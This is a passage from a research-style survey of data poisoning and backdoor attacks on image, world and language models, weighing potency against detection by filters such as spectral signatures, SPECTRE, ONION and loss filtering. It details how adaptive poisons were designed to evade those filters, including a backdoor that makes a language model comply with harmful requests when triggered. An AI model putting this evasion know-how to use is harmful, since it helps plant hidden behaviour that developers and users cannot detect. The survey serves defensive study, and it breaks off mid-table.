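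In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), the poison was harder to detect in the training data than in the running agent. A world model predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action, and the agent plans by comparing these predictions. On a task in which a simulated robot pushes an object, the poisoned training data deviated from a clean model's predictions by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.080 for clean data. Once the agent was running, the poisoned model's predictions were off by 0.171, compared with 0.080 for a clean model. A developer monitoring the robot could have noticed the change, but by then the robot would already have been acting on bad predictions.

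### The tradeoff curve

To draw a tradeoff, one has to fix the attacker's budget, the detector and the measure of potency. Write *V(P)* for the potency of a set of poisons *P*, and *d(P)* for how well the detector picks it out, for example its AUC. The tradeoff curve gives the greatest potency an attacker can achieve while detection stays at or below a limit τ:

$$T(\tau)=\max\{\,V(P)\;:\;d(P)\le\tau\,\}.$$

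The curve can never rise as the limit gets stricter, so if $\tau_1\le\tau_2$, then $T(\tau_1)\le T(\tau_2)$. Any set of poisons that satisfies a strict limit also satisfies a looser one, so the best set under the strict limit can't be better than the best set under the looser one.

This needs no experiment, and it holds for every model and every detector. But it is a weak claim, because a perfectly flat curve satisfies it. If the most potent poisons available to the attacker have an AUC of 0.6, then any limit looser than 0.6 doesn't bind, meaning it doesn't reduce potency. The poisons in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, which happened to have low loss, came close to this case. It is therefore more useful to ask where the limit starts to bind and how steeply potency falls after that.

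Experiments can only partly answer these questions. Each attack tested gives one point, and the true curve passes through or above that point, because a better attack may exist at the same level of detection.

### How steep was the first measured curve?

Frederickson, Moore and colleagues named the problem in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018). They started from an existing attack on LASSO, a linear method that also chooses which features to use. The attack moved each poison to where it did the most damage, usually the edge of the region the attacker allowed. On datasets of spam, credit applications and votes in the US Congress, they mixed two such poisons with 40 legitimate examples. Three of their four outlier detectors gave the poisons the highest scores every time.

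They then added a penalty to the attacker's objective:

$$W'(x)=W(x)-\phi\,\Lambda(x).$$

Here *W* is the damage a poison *x* does, Λ is how much of an outlier it is, and φ sets how much weight the attacker gives to Λ. In the version tested, the penalty was zero if the poison was within a set distance of its nearest clean neighbour and infinite otherwise, so it worked as a hard limit. With this limit, the detectors rarely ranked the poisons highest.

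There is only a toy experiment on how much potency the attacker loses by being stealthy, with 50 clean points in two dimensions and a single poison. With no filter, the poison cut accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. Frederickson and colleagues then tried filters that rejected any new point more than 1, 3 or 5 units from its nearest neighbour. The most damaging poisons that got through left accuracy at 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9%, respectively. Adding a filter removed about three quarters of the damage, but tightening it from 5 units to 1 made almost no further difference, which is a good reason not to describe a tradeoff by a single slope.

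On the three real datasets, outlier scores generally rose as the attacker allowed poisons to stray further. Frederickson and colleagues read this as a clear tradeoff between strength and detectability. But the distance an attacker allows is only a proxy for damage, so these results show the direction of the tradeoff but not its size. They also suggested that attackers need more conspicuous poisons against stable learners, which small changes in the data hardly affect. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

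### Filters that made things worse

The stealthy attack on regression by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues treats detection as a matter of degree. The attacker maximizes

$$\alpha\,L(D_{\text{val}},w^{*})-(1-\alpha)\,R,$$

where *L* is the error of the poisoned model *w\** on a validation set and *R* is the estimated risk of detection. At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage, and lower values put more weight on stealth.

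The risk term depends on how far the poisons lie from the line that fits the clean data. For a single poison, it is lowest when that distance equals one standard deviation of the clean data's errors, which puts the poison about as far from the line as an ordinary clean point. A poison exactly on the line would look normal but would hardly move the model.

The weight α does not measure stealth by itself. In a toy example, the poisons jumped from extreme outliers at α = 1 to ordinary-looking points at α = 0.6, because the risk term was much larger than the damage term. After Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rescaled both terms, the poisons moved inward gradually as α decreased. The effect of changing α therefore depends partly on how the terms are scaled, and two studies that use the same α may describe very different attacks.

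The sweep covered four datasets: loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. With no defence in place, the poisoned model's error fell as α decreased. Stealthier poisons were therefore less potent, as they must be if the search works well.

Defences often failed to help. With α at 0.1, most left linear models with a higher error than no defence, and most also did badly for neural networks. The defence TRIM repeatedly fits a model, keeps the points with the lowest error and fits again. If there are many poisons close to the clean data, the first fit shifts toward the poisons, and some clean points then have the largest errors. In a toy example, TRIM removed several clean points and none of the poisons.

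This result compares stealthy poisons with and without filtering. It does not show that they do more harm than blatant ones, and they do less when neither is filtered. The poisoning rates were also high. Even against the blatant attack, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poison, though BayesClean, the paper's own defence, worked better at high rates. An attacker who has hacked a network of identical sensors might well control that much of the data, but someone attacking instruction data rarely would. However, these poisons were not designed to pass a particular filter, so an attacker who knew the filter should be able to do at least as well.

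### A detector reduced to guessing

Hu and colleagues measured detection and damage on the same system. Their attacker could change the recorded outcome of an action in up to 10% of the 5,000 records used to fine-tune a world model. The attack aimed to push training toward a harmful world model while keeping each altered record about as surprising to a clean model as real records are. A *stealth weight* set the balance between these two aims. The detector measured surprise in the same way and summed it over each recorded sequence of actions.

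| Task | Stealth weight | AUC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Pushing an object | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| Pushing an object | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Walking | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Walking | 0.5 | 0.530 | 10% | 10% |
| Walking | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |
| Walking | 0.99 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

Even with an AUC of 0.864, the detector caught only 40% of the poisoned sequences at a tolerable false-alarm rate. At a stealth weight of 0.9, it performed close to chance on both tasks.

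At that setting, the attack still cut the agent's average score on the pushing task from 1,784 to 1,641, a loss of 8%. Lower stealth weights generally allowed more damage, so stealth did reduce potency, but the attack was still doing harm when this detector stopped working.

It is also probably higher than these figures suggest. Hu and colleagues ran a comparison attack that aimed at a randomly distorted world model instead of a carefully chosen one. As expected, it did less damage on most of the 12 tasks. On the pushing task, though, it did more damage than the optimized attack, cutting the score to 1,476, and it was equally stealthy as measured by how far the data deviated from a clean model's predictions.

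The walking task shows what an attacker gains from knowing the detector. The detector's AUC was 0.520 at stealth weights of both 0.9 and 0.99, but the attack did more damage at the lower weight. The agent's score fell from 866 to 521 in a small test at 0.9, and only from 868 to 775 in the main experiment at 0.99. Scores in the small test varied enormously between episodes, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, an attacker who didn't know that the detector was already near chance at 0.9 might raise the weight to 0.99 and give up much of the damage without becoming harder to detect.

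TRIM again seems to have backfired. When Hu and colleagues applied it to the walking task, the average score dropped from 521 to 183. They suspect that the poisons caused TRIM to remove clean records, as happened in the regression example.

The detector was at a disadvantage because it measured surprise with the same clean model that the attacker had used to design the poisons. A detector that used a different model, or measured something other than surprise, might have done better, and Hu and colleagues do not rule that out.

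### Too many poisons or too few

All these attackers adjusted how unusual each poison was. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) instead studied the number of poisons. They looked at backdoors in image classifiers, where a small pattern stamped on a picture makes the model choose the attacker's class. They argue that an attacker who *over-poisons* gets caught, while one who *under-poisons* plants a backdoor that the developer can easily remove.

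They define both risks as games between an attacker and a defender. In the detection game, they train one model on clean images plus *m* poisons and another on the same total number of clean images. A coin flip decides which model the defender receives. The defender also gets a few trusted images, but not the training data, and has to say whether the model contains a backdoor. In the robustness game, the defender tries to repair the model using trusted images, and the attack's *robustness* is its success rate after the repair. In their experiments, the repair had to stop before accuracy on clean images fell by more than two percentage points.

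The games therefore measure model stealth and survival. Neither says whether a data filter would have found the poisons before training.

They varied the number of poisons on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (1.23 million images in 1,000 classes).

| Dataset and labels on the poisons | Poisons | Attack success rate | AUC for detecting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
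| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, wrong labels | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, wrong labels | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, five poisons created a backdoor that worked most of the time, and the defender could barely tell the poisoned model from a clean one. Gaining the last 30 percentage points of success made the model much easier to detect, but adding more poisons after that hardly made detection easier. The tradeoff was far worse for the attacker on ImageNet, where the backdoor almost never worked when the detection AUC was 0.57.

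Extra poisons also made repair slightly harder. Repairing a CIFAR-10 model lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point with 10 poisons and by nearly two with 2,000. Using trusted images equal to 1% of the training set, Lukas and Kerschbaum cut the success rate of each of the six published attacks they tested to 4% or less on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they needed trusted images equal to 2.5% of the training set for similar results.

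Lukas and Kerschbaum found no data-poisoning attack that was both robust and hard to detect, but some came close to achieving one of the two. An attack with an optimized trigger succeeded 46% of the time on ImageNet with a detection AUC of only 0.55, though repair removed most of its effect. Another attack, which they designed against their own defences, split the trigger into several pieces spread over different poisons. It kept a success rate of at least 35% after repair, but the defender could easily detect the poisoned model.

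This is decent evidence that changing the number of poisons helps the attacker on either detection or survival and hurts on the other. It is weaker evidence that no attack can both evade detection and survive, because the paper varies the number for only one simple type of trigger, and its ImageNet results rest on a few models per setting. All the evidence comes from image models. The paper's detector tries each class in turn as the attacker's possible target, which would not work directly on a language model, whose output is not limited to a fixed set of classes.

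### Making up for weak poisons with more of them

If stealth makes each poison weaker, an attacker can try adding more. The simplest case is a filter that removes a share *T* of the poisons, whichever ones they are. An attacker who needs *K* poisons to get past it has to insert *K*/(1 − *T*), which is 10*K* if the filter catches 90%.

Whether this is practical for an attacker depends on how the number of poisoned documents needed grows with the size of the dataset. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models got proportionally more data, from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The attack used the gibberish documents, which trained the model to write gibberish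 whenever the trigger appeared.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The result was similar when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

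A filter that removed 60% of 250 such documents would leave 100, too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expected this could insert 625, and 250 would get through. The 375 extra documents would be negligible in a web scrape, but in an instruction dataset of a few thousand examples they would be a large share of the data and hard to overlook.

A fixed number of poisons is also harder to find in a larger dataset. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisons and 5% of clean examples, and the attacker adds 250 poisons. With 1,000 clean examples, the filter removes 225 poisons and 50 clean examples, so 82% of what it removes is poison. With 100,000 clean examples, it removes the same 225 poisons but 5,000 clean examples, so only about 4% of what it removes is poison. If the number of poisons an attack needs stays constant as the dataset grows, the attacker gains dataset stealth without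 losing potency.

Souly and colleagues used blatant poisons and no filter, so their result does not show that a constant number of weak, well-disguised poisons would also be enough regardless of dataset size. The pattern also does not hold for every attack. The effect of Draganov and colleagues' poisons depends on what fraction of the dataset is poisoned. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the fine-tuning set and kept the number of poisons fixed, their attack weakened but still had some effect.

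Adding more poisons doesn't always make up for the potency lost by labelling them correctly. Wan and colleagues' correctly labelled poisons did worse than the mislabelled ones even when there were four times as many. Correct labels required far more poisons in Lukas and Kerschbaum's experiments on CIFAR-10, where 750 correctly labelled poisons did slightly worse than five mislabelled ones, and the AUC for detecting the trained model rose from 0.56 to 0.81. The extra poisons used to compensate for correct labels can therefore make the model easier to detect after training.

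### Spreading poisons over several training stages

An attacker can also divide the poisons between datasets. Sanderson and colleagues put poisons with the same trigger in both the instruction data and the preference data that developers use afterwards. Clean preference training had seemed to remove the backdoor learned from the instruction data, but poisoned preference data brought it back.

They tested several ways of dividing the poisons between instruction data and preference pairs, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained directly on the pairs. Poisoning up to 4% of the refusals in the instruction data and none of the preference pairs gave a final success rate of 0%. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%, and poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs gave 100%. Poisoning 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the pairs gave only 60.8% despite the larger total,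 so poisoning the preference pairs had more effect. The percentages refer to two different datasets, so 1.5% is a rough budget, not a fixed number of poisons.

The interaction was stronger when Sanderson and colleagues used the preference pairs to train a reward model instead. Poisoning only the instruction data, or only 5% of the preference pairs, had almost no effect in the end. Poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest.

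These experiments included no data filters, so they don't show how easily a filter would have caught the poisons in either dataset. They do undermine a natural check on model stealth, which is to poison one stage at a time and measure the harm. A developer who did this would conclude that neither dataset posed much risk. However, when Sanderson and colleagues added a round of direct training on clean preference pairs between the two poisoned stages, the clean training suppressed the first backdoor so thoroughly that the poisoned reward model could not revive it.

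## Embedding-outlier and perplexity filters, and the poisons built to pass them

Researchers have tested embedding filters mostly on images and perplexity filters on text. Others then designed poisons to pass each kind of filter, and their experiments show what the attacker had to give up.

### How training makes poisons stand out

A photograph of an aeroplane with one altered pixel and the label "bird" looks like any other photograph of an aeroplane. But a network that trains on a few hundred such images has to learn that the pixel means "bird", since nothing else in them predicts that label. The network therefore gives the pixel a lot of weight, and in its later layers the poisoned images' embeddings move away from those of real birds.

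Four well-known filters rely on this side effect of training. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, examines the network's embeddings, removes the suspicious examples and trains a new network on the rest.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced *activation clustering*, the simplest of the four. For each label, the method takes the embeddings from the network's last hidden layer and compresses each one to about ten numbers. It then splits them into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each point in the group with the nearest centre.

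K-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the filter must then determine whether one of them is poison. One clue is their relative size. Clean classes in these experiments split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison split into groups of about 15% and 85%. A slower but more reliable check is to retrain the network without the suspicious group and then have it classify those examples. If it classifies most of the group's "speed limit" signs as stop signs, they are probably mislabeled stop signs.

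The filter correctly sorted 99.97% of the images in a set of handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It also made no mistakes on a set of film reviews, where the poisons were positive reviews labeled negative, with an odd signature at the end.

Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade the filter, because the attacker would have to make the poisons' embeddings resemble clean ones without controlling how the developer trained the network. But the test conditions were easy, since at least 10% of each targeted class was poison. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the filter separates poisons poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10.

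### The spectral score

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, had more success with triggers that small. For each label, their filter computes the average embedding $\hat R$ and finds the direction *v* in which the embeddings vary most. The score of an example $x_i$ with embedding $R(x_i)$ is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

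The filter removes the highest-scoring examples from every class. The number it removes is 1.5 times the maximum number of poisons the developer expects, so the developer has to guess that maximum.

The poisons score highly if *v* points from the clean examples toward them. Suppose a share ε of the examples with some label are poisons, and their average embedding lies at a distance Δ from the clean average. They then add ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If this is large compared with the natural variation, *v* has to point roughly along that line. Tran and colleagues proved that some threshold puts all but a share ε of each group on the correct side if

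$$\Delta^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 10% poison, the averages have to be at least 7.7σ apart. With 1%, they have to be about 24σ apart. The filter may still work when this condition fails, but the formula suggests two ways for an attacker to hide: use fewer poisons, or bring their embeddings closer to the clean ones.

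On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisons to a class of 5,000 images. The filter usually left at most a few, and the trigger then worked on the retrained models about as rarely as on models trained without poisons. The weakest attack, which had succeeded only 74.2% of the time before filtering, left the most poisons. 57 of its 250 survived, but these were too few to keep the backdoor working. Other weak attacks also tended to leave more poisons than strong ones, as one would expect if a poorly learned backdoor has less influence on the embeddings.

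### SPECTRE and SCAn

Natural variation in clean data can mislead the spectral score. In a two-dimensional example, clean embeddings have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in the other. If 3% of the examples are poisons, displaced by 5 units in the lower-variance direction, they raise the variance there from 1 to only about 1.7. The direction of greatest variation is still the higher-variance one, and the poisons look like clean data along it.

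SPECTRE, a filter from 2021, first rescales the embeddings so that clean data vary equally in every direction (whitening). In the example, both directions would then have a clean variance of 1, and the quiet direction would stand out at 1.7. But the developer doesn't know which data are clean, and rescaling by the variance of the clean and poisoned data together would shrink the quiet direction back to 1 and hide the poison. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the clean variation, which a small share of odd points can't distort much. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which filtering never lowers the share of poison in the data if the developer leaves out either the whitening or the robust estimate.

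*Demon in the Variant* (2019, presented at a conference in 2021) introduced SCAn, which needs a small set of trusted images to learn how embeddings normally vary within a class. It then checks whether each class in the suspect data looks like one group or a mixture of two. A trusted set 1% the size of the training set was enough to defeat attacks with up to eight triggers. The tests covered only images.

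### Can a backdoor avoid separating?

By 2022, these filters had worked well against many kinds of backdoor. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether poisons have to separate from clean data at all. They saw two likely reasons for the separation: the network learns an extremely strong signal for the trigger, because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image, and it learns the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the image's content.

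Their attack counters both. Besides the usual mislabelled poisons, the attacker adds images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The trigger alone no longer determines the label, so the network has to combine it with the rest of the image. The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by using weaker triggers in training than at test time. The full-strength trigger can then outweigh the effect of those images. The training triggers also vary from image to image, which keeps the poisons from clustering.

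In the main experiment, Qi and colleagues put 150 mislabelled poisons in CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They tested a blended trigger (a faint picture laid over the whole image) and a patch trigger (a small pattern in one place). The attacks also used correctly labelled images, 150 for the blended trigger and 300 for the patch. Each cell below gives the share of mislabelled poisons that the filter removed, followed by the attack's success after filtering.

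| Filter | Ordinary blended poisons | Adaptive blended poisons | Adaptive patch poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%; 89.0% | 0%; 76.5% | 0%; 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8%; 58.6% | 13.3%; 62.0% | 10.0%; 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0%; 87.8% | 0%; 76.0% | 0%; 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0%; 87.8% | 0%; 78.2% | 0%; 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4%; 5.7% | 6.9%; 69.0% | 0%; 94.8% |

The strongest evidence that the adaptive design worked comes from SPECTRE, which removed at least 96% of the poisons in each of the six older attacks that Qi and colleagues tried, but almost none of the adaptive ones. Activation clustering and SCAn also missed the ordinary blended poisons, so their failure against the adaptive version is weaker evidence. Both may have failed because there were too few poisons. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of ordinary blended poisons to 300, activation clustering removed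 85.3% and SCAn removed 94.7%.

### What the image attack gave up

With the blended trigger, the adaptive attack's success rate before filtering fell by 12.5 percentage points, and the attack needed twice as many altered images. With the patch trigger, the success rate barely fell. In a separate comparison, the same patch triggers succeeded 100% of the time without the correctly labelled images, but SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisons. With those images included, the triggers succeeded 98.8% of the time and SPECTRE removed none of the poisons.

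Varying the number of correctly labelled images while keeping the number of mislabelled poisons at 150 gives a rough tradeoff curve for the blended trigger.

| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | Success without a filter | Poisons SPECTRE removed | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
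| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

An attacker who expects no filter does best without these images, while one who expects SPECTRE does best with about 200. At that point SPECTRE already misses every poison, so adding more of these images only weakens the backdoor. The figures vary between training runs, which is probably why attack success sometimes rose after a filter that had removed no poisons.

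Backdoor attacks of similar potency can differ greatly in stealth, and weakening an attack does not necessarily hide it. An attack with only 50 ordinary blended poisons succeeded 69.7% of the time, less often than the adaptive attack, but SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poisons and cut the success rate to 8.7%.

The choice of triggers also mattered. When Qi and colleagues kept the correctly labelled images but used the same full-strength trigger in training and at test time, the attack succeeded 52.1% of the time without a filter and 32.5% of the time after SPECTRE.

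### Where the adaptive images were still visible

The adaptive poisons became much easier to detect as their number approached 1,000, because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the counterexamples. Results also varied with the network and the dataset. When Qi and colleagues used VGG-16, a different type of network, spectral signatures removed more than half of both kinds of adaptive poison, though the other three filters removed none. On a dataset of traffic-sign images, spectral signatures removed 74.4% of the patch poisons, but also about a quarter of the clean images.

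The poisons could still be distinguished from clean data, even on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues fitted the best straight boundary between the two groups, using the knowledge of which images were poisons, and found some remaining difference. A real defender lacks that knowledge and could not draw the boundary, but the result means that the attack had weakened the signal enough to evade these four filters but had not removed it. Attackers who control the whole training process can remove the signal completely. Qi and colleagues left open whether attackers who control only some of the data can too.

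Defences that don't use embeddings had mixed results. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model and then trains the model to ignore it. It cut the patch attack's success rate to 2.2% but left the blended attack's at 72.4%. Neural Attention Distillation uses trusted clean images to train the backdoor out of the model. It cut both attacks' success rates to below 20% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from about 92% to 81%. The adaptive design hid the patch poisons from the embedding filters but didn't make the finished backdoor any harder for Neural Cleanse to remove.

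Researchers still use spectral filtering and have adapted it to new kinds of data. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) both apply it to computer code. The 2020 paper found that one direction was not always enough and scored examples along the ten strongest. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the spectral score in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. SPECTRE, a more advanced spectral filter, could not reliably separate poisons from clean data in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), where the attacker hides a backdoor in a small synthetic summary of a dataset.

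### Looking for words that don't belong

Early text backdoors often used a rare word or meaningless string as the trigger. ONION, a method first posted in 2020, looks for such words by deleting one word at a time. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) gives the score of word *i* as

$$f_i=p_0-p_i,$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ is its perplexity without that word. A high score means that the text makes much more sense without the word.

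Suppose a language model gives every word of a ten-word sentence a probability of 1 in 20, so the sentence's perplexity is 20. If an attacker adds a string with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity rises to about 43, even if the other words' probabilities stay the same. Deleting the string brings the perplexity back to 20. Deleting any other word raises it slightly, because the odd string then makes up more of the text.

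The test is less sensitive for long texts. In a 100-word text with the same probabilities, the same string raises the perplexity only from 20 to about 22. A threshold that works for one-sentence film reviews could therefore miss the same trigger in a long answer from an instruction dataset.

ONION was originally designed to clean the inputs of a trained model by deleting suspicious words, but it can also filter data. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses the change in perplexity to score the whole text, so a developer can discard the example instead of repairing it.

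Some attacks avoid this test by using an unusual sentence structure as the trigger instead of a strange word, so deleting any single word doesn't make the text much more natural. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) notes that ONION was not designed to catch such triggers, and reports that a defence aimed at sentence structure did much better. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* tested ONION on poisons that keep the sentence's grammar intact, and ONION missed many more than it found.

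A perplexity filter can detect even an ordinary word if it is out of place. In *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used an automated search to choose a trigger word and added it to the end of each poisoned text. This raised the text's perplexity only slightly, and they describe ONION as ineffective against their attack on most models, especially in sentiment analysis.

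Their results are better for ONION than this suggests. When four models sorted requests by topic, the trigger cut their accuracy to between 7.5% and 20%, and ONION restored it to between 85% and 92%, close to that of models that had never been poisoned. For negative film reviews with the trigger, ONION raised one model's accuracy from 0.9% to 93.0% but the others' only to about 50%. Qiang and colleagues appear to have used ONION on test inputs, so these figures don't directly measure how well it would filter training data. They do suggest that a text can have normal perplexity overall and still contain a word that ONION can find.

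### What filtering by training loss cost

In an early test of data filtering for instruction tuning, Wan and colleagues used a high-loss filter, which removes the examples whose answers a model predicts worst. The filter had drawbacks that are still instructive.

Removing half of the mislabelled poisons this way lowered the trained model's accuracy by 3%. Stopping training after two passes through the data instead of ten weakened the attack more, cutting its success to 21.4% instead of 35.2%, but lowered accuracy by 4.5%. Both defences rely on the poisons being harder to learn than normal examples.

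The filter's performance also depended heavily on when the losses were computed. Wan and colleagues got their best results after two passes through the data, when catching half of the poisons required removing 6.3% of the training set. After six passes, it would have required removing 53.2%, because by then the model had learned the poisons too. With a model that had not yet trained on the data, it would have required removing 22.4%. A developer who doesn't know whether the data contains poisons has no obvious way to find the best time to compute the losses.

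Wan and colleagues did not test this filter on their less potent, correctly labelled poisons. With 200 of these poisons, the attack succeeded 71.6% of the time, but fewer than 100 had little effect. Smaller models were harder to poison this way. A model with 770 million parameters misjudged only 24.8% of the test inputs, less than half the rate for the 3-billion-parameter model.

Even correct labels might not have hidden these poisons from the filter. The attack selects barely positive texts that a model classifies as negative, because those affect training most. These texts are therefore likely to have a high loss even with the right label.

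### Poisons that don't contain their trigger

In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) tested several text filters together against poisons that never mention the trigger. They chose names and everyday phrases as triggers because these appear in real users' messages. They began with overt poisons, which contain the trigger and have the wrong label. An automated search then rewrote each one, balancing its effect on training, its fluency and its dissimilarity to the trigger. A model trained on the rewritten poisons still responds to the trigger, because a combination of other words can push its parameters in much the same direction.

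Each poison had to pass five filters:

- ONION looked for words whose deletion made the text much less surprising.
- STRIP and maxEntropy looked for examples on which a model stayed unusually certain after the researchers disturbed the text, for instance by adding unrelated words.
- SCPD checked whether the model's prediction stayed the same when the sentence was rearranged.
- IMBERT looked for texts to which the model was unusually sensitive.

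Xue and colleagues removed every poison that any filter flagged, then trained a new model on the remaining data. This setup favoured the defender, because the filters could use a model of the same type as the victim's and clean examples stayed in the dataset even if a filter flagged them. Four of the filters used thresholds that each flagged about 5% of clean examples, so in practice they would together have removed between 5% and 20% of the clean data, plus any others that SCPD flagged.

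The table gives the success of 50 poisons before and after filtering, on a task that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The middle column shows an earlier method that also removes the trigger but does not keep the text fluent.

| Model | Overt poisons | Earlier concealed poisons | SteganoBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 97.2% → 5.6% | 53.4% → 43.5% | 87.2% → 71.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 97.3% → 14.6% | 73.2% → 15.6% | 93.5% → 88.1% |
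| BERT-base | 94.3% → 42.1% | 69.5% → 18.3% | 90.5% → 68.4% |

On Llama-3.2-1B, the optimized poisons' success rate was ten percentage points lower than the overt poisons' before filtering but far higher after it. The earlier method lost much more potency, and on BERT-base its poisons were less successful than the overt ones even after filtering. Concealing poisons can therefore be counterproductive if the search doesn't preserve their effect.

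Xue and colleagues also compared SteganoBackdoor with five other attacks designed to look natural, mostly through writing style or sentence structure. SteganoBackdoor needed 80 poisons to reach 99% success on film reviews with RoBERTa-base, and the best of the others needed 160. With those numbers of poisons, success after filtering was 85.1% for SteganoBackdoor and 60.2% for the other attack. One of the style-based attacks needed more than 6,000 poisons.

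### Which parts of the search mattered

Xue and colleagues removed parts of the search to find out how the poisons passed the filters. Each cell below gives the number of poisons out of 50 that survived all five filters, followed by the success after filtering.

| What the search took into account | RoBERTa-base, film reviews | BERT-base, offensive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect and fluency | 3; 14.6% | 13; 40.3% |
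| Effect and dissimilarity to the trigger | 13; 34.5% | 4; 12.4% |
| Effect, fluency and dissimilarity | 23; 56.8% | 32; 65.3% |
| All three, with a limit on which words it could use | 37; 88.1% | 45; over 99% |

The attack needed both fluency and dissimilarity to pass the combined filters. Fluency alone scored 14.6% after filtering on RoBERTa-base, the same as the overt poisons. This makes sense because an overt poison can already be a fluent sentence, and most of the other filters respond to the trigger's effect on the model. Dissimilarity alone did not work well either, since replacing words without regard to fluency leaves the kind of oddity that ONION is designed to detect.

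These poisons were explicitly adaptive to ONION, because the search for them used a stricter perplexity limit than the filter did. In the film-review test, the filters still removed 13 of the 50 poisons in the full version of the attack, but the remaining 37 were enough for it to work.

### A dependence on the tokenizer

The optimized poisons, unlike the overt ones, often fail on models whose tokenizer differs from the one they were built for. A tokenizer splits text into the tokens a model reads, and different model families split the same sentence differently. Poisons that Xue and colleagues optimized for RoBERTa's tokenizer succeeded 93.5% of the time on RoBERTa-base but only 5.5% on BERT-base. Poisons built with the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model worked 97.2% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version, which has the same tokenizer, but only 7.9% on Llama-3.2-3B.

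The attacker therefore has to know the victim's tokenizer, but not the model's size or weights. The tokenizer is easy to find out if the victim is a company that fine-tunes a public model. The result also suggests that the poisons work more through the exact sequence of tokens than through the meaning of the sentences. Their dependence on the tokenizer makes them harder to investigate, because a filter that uses a model with a different tokenizer may miss the backdoor. Defenders might also benefit from this dependence by choosing a tokenizer the attacker doesn't expect.

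### How far the text results go

All the SteganoBackdoor tests used classification. Even the language models of up to 14 billion parameters only had to choose a label from a short list, so the results don't show that similar poisons could control a long, free-form answer. The five filters did not include spectral signatures or a model judge.

There is also no adequate test of whether people would notice the poisons. Xue and colleagues hid one poison among 99 clean reviews and asked six doctoral students to look for anything suspicious. Two of the students found it. The researchers draw no conclusion from such a small test, and poison was also far more common in it than in the actual attack.

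The test is even less informative because the students did not see the labels. The hidden poison was a complaint about micromanagement, labelled "positive" in the training set, and anyone who saw both the text and the label would have reason to be suspicious. None of the five filters compares a text with its label. Wan and colleagues' loss filter does, and a model judge could too. Either might catch many of these poisons, although real datasets also contain accidental labelling mistakes.

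### Did the poisons need what the filters measured?

Each filter measured some property that earlier poisons had in common, and the price of doing without that property varied a great deal.

| Property | Filters that look for it | What it cost to do without it |
|---|---|---|
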